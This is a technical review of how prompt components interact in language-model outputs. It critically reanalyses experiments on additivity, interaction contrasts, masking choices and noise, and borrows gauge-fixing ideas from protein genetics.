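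Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when N is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In their tests on tabular data, it improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions for up to 90 features if the budget was large, but made estimates of three-way interactions worse above 30 features. The proof assumes that the correction and the training of the trees use separate runs, but in practice using the same runs for both worked better.

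ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX on most of the 54 data sets, but there is little evidence for prompts. Only one data set was purely linguistic, with 14 features and DistilBERT as the model. For most of the data sets with more than 25 features, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which favours a method that uses trees. The researchers also ran ProxySPEX with default trees and without its usual tuning, so the comparison may understate what it can do. On CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, ProxySHAP gave the best explanations for its running time, but the correction took about ten times as long and did not help.

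### Controlling false discoveries in machine learning

A high R² on new masks shows that a list of interactions predicts well as a whole, but not how many of its entries are false. None of these three methods limits the number of false entries.

One way to find interactions that matter is to use knockoffs, artificial features that have the same statistical relationships as the real ones but no effect on the outcome. The researcher trains a model on both and checks how often it appears to find interactions that involve a knockoff. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2025), Winston Chen and colleagues use this idea in a method called Diamond. They found that common interaction scores are unsuitable unmodified, because two features with strong separate effects can get a high score without interacting. Diamond removes the additive part of each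 score before comparing real features with knockoffs.

Knockoffs are usually hard to make because the analyst has to know how the real features are distributed. With randomly masked prompts, the analyst knows the distribution because they chose it. They can add 100 columns of coin flips to the table of masks without changing any prompt, and then train the trees. Any reported interaction that involves one of these columns is false, so counting these interactions gives a rough idea of how many of the others are false. This requires no extra runs of the model. It would not work with SPEX, whose masks follow a fixed design.

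### Where sparsity and hierarchy fail

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees do poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Butler's test function had ten interactions among random groups of five features and none among smaller groups. A tree chooses the first feature to check by how much that feature alone improves the prediction, and in a pure interaction no single feature improves it. Geneticists who filter on single effects miss interactions for the same reason. SPEX does not have this weakness, because the signs in step 3 identify a whole group at once. It would therefore handle an exact exclusive-or between "never" and "fails" better than ProxySPEX would.

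The evidence for hierarchy is also weaker than it looks. Butler and colleagues listed the groups of features with the largest Fourier coefficients for film reviews and captioned images. The smaller groups made by leaving out one feature were also on the list more than 80% of the time. But this doesn't show that the smaller groups have any effect by themselves, because any pure conjunction produces the same pattern. The coefficients for "green", "hand" and the pair are all 1.5 in size, although neither word has any effect without the other. A conjunction of five words has 32 coefficients, and all but possibly the constant are equal in size. The result also may not hold for chatbots, because the models tested, DistilBERT and CLIP, don't generate text.

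Masking half the features makes interactions among many features hard to detect. Suppose ten words must all be present to raise the log-odds of an answer by 6. All ten remain in only one masked prompt in 1,024, so the interaction adds as little variance as a single word that shifts the log-odds by 0.37. A search would probably miss it, and an explanation that omits it would still have a high R², even though masking any of the ten words in the full prompt changes the answer. Results from such masks therefore cannot show that interactions among many features are rare in full prompts. If the analyst keeps 90% of the words instead, all ten remain in 35% of the masked prompts.

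Random masking can miss the effect of a repeated instruction. If a prompt contains ten copies of an instruction and any one is enough to produce the behavior, masking each copy with probability one half removes all ten in only one of 1,024 runs on average, and lighter masking removes them all even less often. The analyst should therefore treat the copies as a single feature and mask them together.

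## How non-additive prompts are in experiments

Single-feature effects explain nearly all of the variation in the output in some prompt experiments and less than half in others. These figures are not directly comparable because researchers varied different parts of the prompt and scored the output on different scales.

### Irrelevant details

Prompts are most nearly additive when the varying parts have nothing to do with the question. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, placed irrelevant text before a question with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. They varied the animals in a list of ten, the wording of a 20-sentence story, the typos in that story, or the values in a block of metadata. These four kinds of variation, three questions and 16 open models made 192 combinations. For each combination, they ran 12,000 random versions of the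 prompt and fitted an additive model to the log-odds of one answer against the other. On held-out versions, the median R² was about 0.75, and 90% of the combinations fell between 0.54 and 0.93.

The log-odds come directly from the model, not from sampled answers, so they have no sampling noise. The additive model for the wordings, typos and metadata has at most 200 coefficients, and thousands of prompts are enough to estimate them well. Most of the quarter that the additive model leaves unexplained must therefore come from interactions.

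Boix-Adsera and Tessler also measured the interactions exactly in smaller experiments. Each of ten positions in a list could hold one of two animals, and they ran all 1,024 lists on Qwen2.5-7B, repeating this with 16 random sets of animals. On average, the effects of single positions accounted for 87.3% of the variance in the log-odds, interactions between pairs for 9.5%, and interactions among three or more positions for 3.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, single effects and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals, and for ten sentences with two wordings each.

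These shares are consistent with sizeable interactions. The 87.3% comes from ten single coefficients and the 9.5% from 45 pairs, so a typical pair coefficient is √[(9.5/45)/(87.3/10)] = 0.16 times a typical single one. Swapping one animal changes the log-odds by twice its coefficient, and the interaction contrast between two swaps is four times their pair coefficient, so a typical contrast is about 31% of a typical effect. Each animal also interacts with nine others. With interactions of every order included, the effect of one swap varies from list to list with a standard deviation of at least 57% of a typical effect. If the effects and these variations are both roughly normal, a swap shifts the log-odds opposite to its usual direction in about one list in six.

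Rewording the sentence around the list made little difference to additivity. Boix-Adsera and Tessler put the same 1,000 lists into 16 differently worded frames and plotted the log-odds against the sum of the animals' scores. The lines for the different frames were parallel, so changing the frame shifted the log-odds by about the same amount for every list. The additive model generally predicted less well when a list repeated an animal. This could be because the model was fitted only to lists without repeats, or because the copies were redundant with each other.

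### Format, persona and urgency in code prompts

Instructions in a working prompt apply to the same task, so they have more opportunity to interact. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of constraint, each with three levels. The prompt could ask for the code in JSON, in XML or in no particular format. It could assign the model no persona, a generic developer persona, or the persona of a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. It could add no urgency, a moderate request for care, or an emergency in which someone might lose their job. They tested all 27 combinations on five OpenAI models with 164 Python problems, and scored each combination by the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt.

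For each of the eight combinations that use all three constraints, they computed

I = all three − format only − persona only − urgency only + 2 × none

A negative value means the combination did worse than the separate effects would predict. The average was −7.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. The lowest value, −12.2, was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency.

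Jadhav and colleagues call I the three-way interaction, but it also includes all three pairwise interactions. To isolate the three-way term, they needed to subtract the results for pairs of constraints, as the Möbius formula does. The −12.2 could come entirely from the pairwise interaction between JSON and moderate urgency.

Calling these shortfalls "degradation" is also misleading, because adding all three constraints to a bare prompt barely lowered the score. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.2% of the problems with all three constraints and 73.8% with none, a difference of one problem. JSON alone had raised its score to 79.3% and moderate urgency alone to 82.3%, but these gains disappeared when all three constraints were combined.

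They conclude that XML causes less interference than JSON. The average of I supports this in GPT-4o-mini (−10.7 with JSON and −4.6 with XML) but not in GPT-4o (−1.1 with JSON and −7.3 with XML).

### The same results in log-odds

GPT-4o's XML results look suspicious because the additive predictions run from 92.1% to 94.5%, although the model never scored above 87.8% in any condition. As scores approach 100%, a constraint has fewer failures left to remove, so gains in percentage points have to shrink. Adding the effects in log-odds accounts for this.

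| | GPT-4o-mini: JSON, expert, moderate urgency | GPT-4o: XML, expert, moderate urgency |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Separate results | JSON 79.3%, expert 71.3%, urgency 82.3% | XML and expert as one shift 86.0%, urgency 87.8% |
| Prediction, adding percentage points | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| Prediction, adding log-odds | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Measured | 73.2% | 87.8% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 12.2 | 6.7 |
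| Shortfall after adding log-odds | 11.7 | 4.2 |

Some of the separate results can be calculated from the published predictions by subtraction. For GPT-4o, the predictions give only the sum of the XML and expert effects, so the table treats the two as one shift of 6.7 points. If the expert persona alone moved the score by up to three points in either direction, the shortfall in the last row would be between 4.0 and 4.9.

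The output scale therefore accounts for more than a third of the GPT-4o shortfall and almost none of the GPT-4o-mini shortfall. The correction is only partial, because the log-odds of an average score differ from the average of the log-odds on each problem.

### How uncertain the shortfalls are

With 164 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The formula for I combines five scores and counts one of them twice, so its standard error would be about 8.8 points if the scores were independent. They are not, because every condition uses the same problems. The published tests imply that about one problem in six changed its outcome between two conditions, which brings the standard error down to roughly 6 points. The −12.2 is then about two standard errors from zero, and it is the most extreme of 32 values across four models. The −6.7 is about one. (The programs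 always chose the most probable token, so this uncertainty is about other problems of the same kind.)

Jadhav and colleagues report significant results, but their tests compare pairs of conditions and do not test the interaction. For GPT-4o-mini, they compared extreme urgency alone (82.9%) with the −12.2 combination (73.2%) and found p = 0.004. Additive effects could produce the same drop if the added constraints were harmful. Jadhav and colleagues also picked the best single constraint and the worst triple combination, which makes a large difference more likely.

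All eight values of I for a given model use the same baseline, so eight negative values are not independent evidence. An additive model based on the averages of all 27 conditions predicts 77.2% for GPT-4o-mini with no constraints, 3.4 points more than it scored. Because the formula counts the baseline twice, this shortfall contributes −6.8 to every value of I, which is most of the −7.6 average. The same additive model is off by only 1.7 points for the combination with I = −12.2, and by 1.3 for the GPT-4o combination in the table. Either the prompt with no constraints scored low by chance, or adding any one of several constraints helps and adding more helps little.

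The second pattern seems clear in o3-mini, a reasoning model that Jadhav and colleagues left out of the interaction analysis because of ceiling effects. It solved 59.8% of the problems with no constraints and between 77% and 92% with one or more. If their effects were additive, three constraints that each add at least 17 points would together raise the score above 110%. Even in log-odds, the additive prediction is at least 94%, higher than any score the model achieved. This looks like redundancy, and it is larger than any interaction Jadhav and colleagues report. But it might have a mundane cause, such as a fault in extracting code from the model's unformatted answers, since its score with no constraints was lower than any other model's.

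### Components of an agent

A good additive fit can also mislead. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) studied agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps. The prompt could include or omit each of five blocks of text, which covered planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

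| Effects in the model | Coefficients | R² | R² on left-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single components | 6 | 0.916 | 0.872 |
| Single components and pairs | 16 | 0.937 | 0.748 |

The last column comes from leaving out one combination at a time and predicting it from the other 31. Adding pairs improved the fit but made these predictions worse, so Liu concludes that interference between components is mainly additive and that developers can assess each component independently.

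The drop from 0.872 to 0.748 adds no information to the ordinary R². In a complete design like this, leaving out a combination divides its error by 1 − k/32, where k is the number of coefficients. With 16 coefficients, every error doubles and its square quadruples, so the result is 1 − 4 × 0.063 = 0.748. The pairwise model would have needed an ordinary R² of about 0.97 to match the simpler model's 0.872. Still, the pairs did add very little, absorbing only 0.021 of the variance. Ten arbitrary terms would be expected to absorb about 0.032 if everything the simpler model left unexplained were noise.

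The high R² comes mostly from one component, tool use, which alone explains 86% of the variance, partly because its text includes the command for submitting an answer. The average score is 0.20 for combinations with tool use and 0.04 for those without it. Among the 16 combinations with tool use, the individual effects of the other four components explain only 37% of the variance. The standard deviation of these 16 scores is 0.04, which is about how much one combination's score varied when Liu repeated it with different random seeds. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the four components are additive.

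Repeating the runs also shrank the most striking interaction. In the single run of all 32 combinations, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score when added to tool use, but adding both barely changed it. Their interaction contrast was 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. Averaged over ten seeds, it was 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = +0.045. Liu presents the related three-way term, +0.175 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.352, as exploratory. Liu also describes many cases in which a component lowers the score when added to a small set of components but raises it when added to a larger one. None of the 20 largest cases is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

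### Right and wrong examples

A larger experiment used exact probabilities, which avoids the noise but not the problem of scale. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two models to complete "3+2=". The prompt could start with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any subset of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, such as "2+2=3". They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts and scored each by dividing the probability of "5" by its probability after the bare question. This score is a risk ratio, and the interaction contrast between two examples, measured from the bare question, is the RERI.

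Single effects explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, after adjusting for the number of coefficients. (Liu attributes similar figures to a pairwise model, but they come from single effects alone.) Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the explained variance to about 85% for Mistral-7B and 80% for GPT-OSS-20B.

The additive models greatly overestimated the score of the simplest prompt, the bare question. Its score is 1 by definition, but the models predicted 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. As probabilities, that is 61% instead of 38%, and 73% instead of 22%. Lauziere and colleagues read these predictions, which are the models' intercepts, as estimates of the baseline, but a regression can fit the other 8,191 prompts well and still be far off on the bare question.

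Two wrong examples together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. When both examples in a pair were wrong, 11 of the 14 interaction terms selected for Mistral-7B and 7 of the 9 selected for GPT-OSS-20B were positive. Lauziere and colleagues call this a softening effect of repeated misinformation.

The probability scale could produce this effect by itself, because a probability cannot fall below zero. In the additive model for Mistral-7B, the five wrong examples together subtract 1.61 from an intercept of 1.60, so the prediction for a prompt with all five is slightly negative. Some interactions must be positive to prevent this. Two wrong examples that each halved the probability of "5" would have a contrast of +0.25 in probability but zero in log-probability. Lauziere and colleagues do not report the analysis in log-probability, so it is unclear whether any softening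 would remain.

### Idioms and negation

Words whose meanings depend on each other should interact more than unrelated words do. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested this on two older models, GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in hidden words. They masked pairs of words in Wikipedia sentences and computed the interaction contrast for the probability of every word in the vocabulary. They then reduced all these contrasts to one number by taking the length of the list as a vector and dividing by the length of the original output. (They call the measure a Shapley-Taylor index, but it uses only one context, with all the other words present.)

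In BERT, words that belonged to the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", interacted more strongly than average pairs at the same distance. In GPT-2 this held only when the words were further apart and further from the word being predicted. Distance mattered more than idioms in both models. Interactions weakened as the two words moved apart, and fell sharply as the predicted word moved away from them. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant text more like an unordered collection of words. The measure has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a conjunction such as an idiom from redundancy between neighbouring words.

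Larger groups of words can also interact, as in a question with negation. Qin and colleagues analyse the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", which has four animals as possible answers. They treat the 13 words of the question and answers as features and keep the rest of the prompt fixed, so the analysis requires 8,192 masked prompts. On a scale where the largest interaction has size 1, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" is 0.62, and the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" is 0.52.

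### Interactions that change with the template

When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the fixed part of the prompt, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, going from 0.62 to 0.61. But the four-word interaction fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the correct answer, "dogs", to "chickens".

They measured such changes in 50 open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each question and pair of templates, they kept every interaction with a size above 0.1 under at least one template. If an interaction is I under one template and I′ under the other, its change is

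|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2]

The change in an interaction from one template to another is 0 if the interaction stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2, the maximum, whenever it changes sign. A model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity is the average change over interactions, template pairs and questions.

The 50 models' scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. These are large values. If every interaction kept its sign and changed by the same factor, that factor would be about 4.5 for a score of 1.27.

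When a new template changed the model's answer, about half of the interactions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% were stable. Most interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, including 60% to 80% of them in the individual questions that Qin and colleagues show. Two prompts can therefore get the same answer even though detailed explanations of that answer differ greatly.

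But the metric exaggerates some changes. The four-word interaction above counts as a full reversal, with the maximum value of 2, although it mostly disappeared. An interaction that moves from +0.11 to −0.01 gets the same value as one that moves from +0.9 to −0.9. Qin and colleagues varied the 0.1 threshold and found that the models' ranking hardly changed, but this does not show how much of each score comes from interactions that stay near zero.

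Interactions among many words were the least stable, and this too may be partly a result of the arithmetic. A Möbius coefficient for k features adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If a new template shifts each output by an independent random amount, the typical change in the coefficient is 2^(k/2) times as large as the typical shift, which is twice as large for a pair and 32 times as large for a group of ten. Real shifts are probably not independent, so part of the instability may reflect how the model works. Qin and colleagues do not report how much instability random shifts alone would produce.

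Sensitivity was lower with instruction fine-tuning, larger models, worked examples in the prompt, and dense architectures, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. In each case, the reduction came mainly from interactions among few words, meaning up to a third of the words, or four in the question about eggs. Whether unstable coefficients mean that the model itself is unstable depends on how well the data determine them.

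### Effects that reverse between prompts and tasks

The effect of a single word can also depend on the sentence around it. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, tested 100 adjectives as instructions on 285 multiple-choice questions, then put the five most influential adjectives for each of five models into different templates. One template stated the adjective as an instruction, and another asked the model to act as an expert with that quality. The expert template reversed the sign of the average effect in 9 of 25 cases by the paper's count, though its table marks ten. Six of the ten are shifts of about one percentage point or less in OpenAI models, which could easily be noise. The largest reversal is in DeepSeek-R1, where the effect of "advanced" went from −0.5 to +4.9 points.

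Malmqvist also reports strong interactions between adjectives, but the evidence is a chart of correlations between their effects across questions. In o3, "academic" tends to help on questions where "plain" hurts. Such a correlation does not show what happens when a prompt contains both words. Malmqvist describes an experiment that would show this, by measuring each adjective's effect with another held fixed, but gives no table of the results.

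Prompt edits may work differently from task to task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined 2,095 edits made by software that rewrites prompts. Edits that added redundant or irrelevant text were associated with a 6.0-point drop in accuracy on tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, and a 3.2-point rise on common-sense questions. Of the 60 combinations of edit and task they tested, only two remained significant after correction for false discoveries. The drop was one of them but the rise was not, so the reversal is unconfirmed. The edits were not randomly assigned, and the software often changed several things at once. Even a confirmed difference would show only that an edit's effect depends on the task, not how edits combine in one prompt.

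### Why some prompts are nearly additive

The most important difference is probably how relevant the features are to the question. Combining "trout" with "heron" from a list of animals does little to help a model choose between 5 and 7, but a model has to combine the words in an idiom or a negated question to answer correctly. On short HotpotQA prompts, where the answer depends on several sentences together, SPEX explained more than twice as much of the variance as single-sentence scores did. Redundant features interact too, and the constraints that each helped o3-mini are a likely example.

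Features with weak effects also tend to combine more additively. Suppose features shift some internal quantity by small amounts, and the output depends smoothly on that quantity. Then each feature's separate effect is proportional to its shift, and the interaction between two features is proportional to the product of their shifts. Features a tenth as strong would have a tenth of the effect but a hundredth of the interaction. Most of the details that Boix-Adsera and Tessler varied had weak individual effects, which favours additivity whether or not the details are relevant.

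Their choice of log-odds also helped, because effects that add up in log-odds can interact strongly in probability. The studies of code, agents and arithmetic all used accuracy, F1 or ratios of probabilities. Some of their interactions might disappear in log-odds, as part of the GPT-4o shortfall did, and new ones might appear.

Swapping and masking are also different tests. When Boix-Adsera and Tessler replaced one animal with another, the prompt remained an ordinary list. Qin and colleagues masked words in every combination, so many of their prompts were fragments. A model's response to a fragment may depend on which few words remain, and this adds interactions that are weak evidence of how it responds to complete prompts.

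Averaging over questions can make interactions look smaller, because positive and negative ones can cancel. Jadhav et al. and Liu averaged each combination's score over at least 100 problems, while Qin et al. computed interactions for one question at a time.

None of these experiments varied relevance while holding the other differences fixed. A direct test would put irrelevant details and relevant instructions in the same prompt, give each feature two sensible versions, and run every combination on each question. With five features of each kind, this takes 1,024 runs per question. If the relevant features still interacted more strongly in log-odds after allowing for the size of their separate effects, relevance itself would be the likely reason.

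## What the data cannot identify

An analyst who has run every combination of ten binary features knows all 1,024 outputs, but still has to choose how to divide them into separate effects and interactions. Most analysts run only some of the combinations, so they are also missing some of the outputs. More runs can supply the missing outputs, but can't determine how to divide them.

### Moving an effect between single features and pairs

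In the "green hand" example, the log-odds of "beginner" are 3 when both words are present and −3 otherwise. An analyst could describe these outputs with a constant, a coefficient for each state of each word (present or absent), and a coefficient for each of the four combinations. The prediction for a prompt is the constant plus the three coefficients that apply to it. The table gives three possible sets of coefficients.

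| Coefficient | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3 | 3 | −1.5 |
| "green" present / masked | 0 / 0 | 0 / −6 | 1.5 / −1.5 |
| "hand" present / masked | 0 / 0 | 0 / −6 | 1.5 / −1.5 |
| Both present | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only "green" present | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Only "hand" present | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Neither present | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

All three sets predict all four outputs exactly. In set 1, neither word has an effect alone, and the whole effect comes from the pair. In set 2, masking either word does great harm, and masking the other as well adds none. This ambiguity is called gauge freedom, and it arises because the model has nine coefficients for four outputs, so the analyst can choose five of the coefficients freely. Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, stress that the ambiguity comes from the form of the model, not from the type or amount of data. It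 affects pair coefficients as much as single ones. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* explains that in standard models of proteins, one can change any chosen coupling between two amino acids and keep every prediction the same by adjusting other coefficients.

The interaction contrast, however, is 6 in every column when calculated from the four pair coefficients, because it depends only on the outputs.

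Geneticists resolve gauge freedom by "fixing the gauge", which means adding constraints until only one set of coefficients remains. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such constraints that includes most of the commonly used ones. In its hierarchical gauges, the researcher chooses how often each state occurs at each position, and every coefficient becomes an average over sequences drawn with those frequencies. Giving one sequence all the weight produces the "wild-type gauge", and weighting all states equally produces the "zero-sum gauge". For a prompt, the frequency is the probability of keeping a word. If the analyst keeps each word with probability q, the average effect of "green" is 6q. Set 1 corresponds to q = 0, set 3 to q = 1/2 and set 2 to q = 1.

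Posfai and colleagues fitted a pairwise model to the measurements of the protein GB1. The model covers four sites with 20 possible amino acids at each, and 238 of its 2,481 coefficients are redundant. In the zero-sum gauge, the wild type scores 4.47 above the average variant. Single effects account for 2.32 of this and pairs for 2.15, so interactions seem to supply almost half of the wild type's advantage. In the wild-type gauge, the constant equals the wild type's score, and interactions contribute nothing to it. The contribution attributed to interactions therefore depends on the choice of gauge as well as on the protein.

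A well-chosen gauge can still make a pattern easier to see. When the researchers averaged only over variants with the amino acid glycine at site 41, the largest pair coefficients all involved replacing that glycine, and these coefficients roughly cancelled the effects of mutations at the other three sites. This is masking in Bateson's sense, because losing the glycine usually destroys binding, and the other mutations then hardly matter.

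Many analysts penalise large coefficients when they fit a model. A penalty on the squared coefficients selects a single set but, unlike gauge fixing, also changes the model's predictions.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar remedy from machine learning. It defines a pure interaction as variation in the output that no smaller group of features can explain. To purify a pair table, the algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the matching single coefficient, then does the same for the columns. It repeats this until every row and column average is zero, then moves the averages of the single coefficients into the constant. In set 1, the "green" row (6, 0) has an average of 3, so it becomes (3, −3). One pass over the rows and columns leads to set 3. The algorithm may need more passes if the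 features are correlated.

The interactions in AND and OR have the same size but opposite signs under the formulas in Lengerich and colleagues' paper, although the paper concludes that they are the same because each function is an exclusive-or with single effects added. The contrasts likewise have opposite signs, at +6 for the conjunction "green hand" and −6 for the redundant French words. The purified coefficients also depend on how often each combination occurs, which the analyst chooses when masking prompts. An analyst who reports these coefficients should therefore state the masking probabilities and the interaction contrast.

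### Changing what masking means

Gauge fixing rewrites a fixed set of outputs. A new masking method changes the outputs themselves, except for the one on the full prompt.

In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a blank might lead the model to guess "never" from the context. Suppose the log-odds of a positive rating are 3 for the full sentence, −3 with only "fails" deleted and 3 with both words deleted. If deleting only "never" gives −3, the interaction contrast is 12. If replacing it with a blank gives +1 and the other outputs stay the same, the contrast is 8, and the effect of "never" in the full sentence falls from 6 to 2. Both results are correct, but they differ because the first compares "never" with its absence and the second compares it with a blank that the model may fill in.

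Masked prompts may also be unlike anything in the training data, especially when most of the words are missing. BERT was trained to fill in mask tokens, but most models that generate text were not. The output is exact and repeatable, but we may learn little from it about how the model combines the remaining words in ordinary text. Running more masked prompts does not help, because the missing information is about unmasked prompts.

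The best protection is to swap a feature for a sensible alternative, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler did with animals in a list, and leave most of the prompt intact. Where no natural alternative exists, the analyst can repeat the measurement with deletion, a neutral token and several random words. If the contrast has the same sign each time, it probably does not depend on the masking method.

### The dispute over reference-free analysis

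Geneticists disagree about whether to measure each mutation's effect in one chosen reference protein, as reference-based analysis does. Reference-free analysis instead defines an amino acid's effect as the average phenotype of all variants that contain it minus the average phenotype of all variants.

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue for the reference-free method in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*. Their example has the same structure as "green hand": one of four genotypes has the value 1 and the others have 0. They predict all four values by adding single effects measured from one genotype. Depending on which genotype they start from, the squared correlation between predicted and true values is 0, 33% or 67%, and the sign of the pairwise interaction also changes. The correlations exaggerate the difference, though, because every starting point gives three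 correct predictions and one that is off by exactly 1, so the total squared error is always the same.

Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 protein data sets. In each, reference-free single and pairwise effects, passed through an S-shaped curve, explained at least 92% of the variance. Reference-based effects calculated directly from individual variants predicted higher-order mutants poorly, with a median R² below 0.2.

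*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* replies that most of the original studies did not calculate effects that way. They fitted reference-based coefficients to all the data by least squares, which gives exactly the same predictions as the reference-free fit. Park and colleagues point out that a regression limited to low orders does not recover the true effects of mutations in the reference protein. Both points are correct, because the fits can make the same predictions even when the reference-based coefficients are not the true effects.

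Dupic, Phillips and Desai, who wrote the reply, prefer reference-based coefficients for tracing how a particular protein evolved, since each mutation arose in a particular background. For populations that constantly reshuffle their genes, they prefer averages. They also note that "reference-free" coefficients depend on which mutations the study includes, so adding a mutation or holding one fixed can change the coefficients of all the others. For prompts, the choice of coefficients is usually easier. Someone debugging a single prompt has a natural reference in the prompt itself, while someone choosing an instruction for thousands of prompts needs an average over prompts like those.

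The two groups also disagree about a dataset, and no change of coding scheme can settle this disagreement. In a study of how an antibody binds to influenza B, 99.9% of the 65,536 variants were at the limits of what the experiment could measure, nearly all at the lower limit. An additive model explained 1% of the variance without a curve and 97% with one. Park and colleagues infer that the limited range hid simple additive effects. Dupic and colleagues instead suspect a strong high-order interaction, in which several mutations do nothing separately and produce binding only together. Measurements at the lower limit cannot distinguish these explanations. The same difficulty arises when a language model fails almost every question in a test, but the analyst can often resolve it by using the log-odds of the right answer, which keep changing even where accuracy stays at zero.

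### Cutting the model off at pairs

A regression without interaction terms can attribute part of the variation that interactions produce to individual features. For "green hand", the best additive fit has a constant of −4.5 and adds 3 for each word. It explains 67% of the variance, although neither word has any effect when added alone to the fully masked prompt. Adding the pair term lowers each word's coefficient from 3 to 0 but leaves its average effect at 3. If the data don't cover all combinations equally, for example because some are missing, the average effects can also change as interaction terms are added.

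A cutoff also restricts the shape of the whole set of outputs. Zhou, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes*, note that in any pairwise model the average output is a quadratic function of the number of mutations from any starting sequence. For a prompt, let M(d) be the average output over all ways of masking d features. If a is the average effect of masking one feature in the full prompt and b is the average interaction contrast, a pairwise model implies

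M(d) = v(full) + d × a + [d(d − 1)/2] × b

because d masked features form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. The graph of M is a parabola, so it cannot fall sharply and then level off.

This gives a test that takes little compute. For any parabola, M(3) − 3M(2) + 3M(1) − M(0) is zero. In the earlier four-way example, the log-odds are 6 with all four words present and −6 otherwise, so the expression equals −6 + 18 − 18 − 6 = −12, and a pairwise model must be wrong. In a long prompt, the analyst can estimate the averages from random masks, for example with 0, 10, 20 and 30 features masked. A result of zero does not prove that pairs are enough, because higher-order interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the averages.

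Zhou and colleagues avoid a cutoff by assuming that a mutation's effect becomes harder to predict as the background changes. In one of their models, each site has a decay factor. If two backgrounds differ at sites with factors of 0.1 and 0.3, the expected correlation between a mutation's effects in them is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. They estimate these factors from the data and attach an uncertainty to every prediction. The model still needs an assumption to fill the gaps in the data, but it is weaker than assuming that all higher-order interactions are zero. Across protein, RNA and yeast data, their methods consistently predicted better than the alternatives they tested.

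### Noise in high-order interactions

A Möbius coefficient for k features combines 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output has an independent error with variance σ², the coefficient has a variance of 2ᵏσ². An analyst who estimates a probability near 50% from 100 sampled answers per prompt gets a standard error of 5 percentage points for each prompt.

| Features in the interaction | Prompts needed | Standard error, in percentage points |
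|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 160 |

To reduce the standard error of the ten-way interaction to 5 percentage points, the analyst would need 102,400 answers for each of the 1,024 prompts, or about 105 million in total.

Averaging over backgrounds makes a coefficient more precise. With ten features, the average contrast for a pair combines 256 separate contrasts, which lowers its standard error from 2σ to σ/8 but takes 1,024 runs instead of four. Running one pair's four prompts 256 times each would give the same standard error for that pair. The advantage of averaging is that the same 1,024 runs give equally precise estimates for all 45 pairs.

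Some high-order interactions can be distinguished from noise. Dupic and colleagues report five-way coefficients of up to 0.5 in data from more than 65,000 antibody variants, about a hundred times their estimate of the error. They also simulated a protein with 12 sites in which the three-way terms had the same total size as the single effects but added little to the variance explained. A small contribution to R² therefore does not show that an interaction is noise. Comparing the interaction's coefficient with its standard error is a better test.

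### Combinations that never occur

Poelwijk and colleagues note that if two mutations always occur together in the data, infinitely many pairs of separate effects fit equally well. A single missing combination is enough to leave an interaction undetermined. Suppose a company's stored prompts never contain instruction A without instruction B. The average log-odds of a refusal are −3 with neither, −1 with B alone and 3 with both. If x is the unknown result for A alone, the interaction contrast is

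3 − x − (−1) + (−3) = 1 − x

The unknown average, x, could be anything. An additive model fits the three known averages perfectly by assuming x = 1, so a perfect fit is no evidence of additivity here. Functional ANOVA does not determine x either, because its decomposition is unique only when the data cover enough feature combinations.

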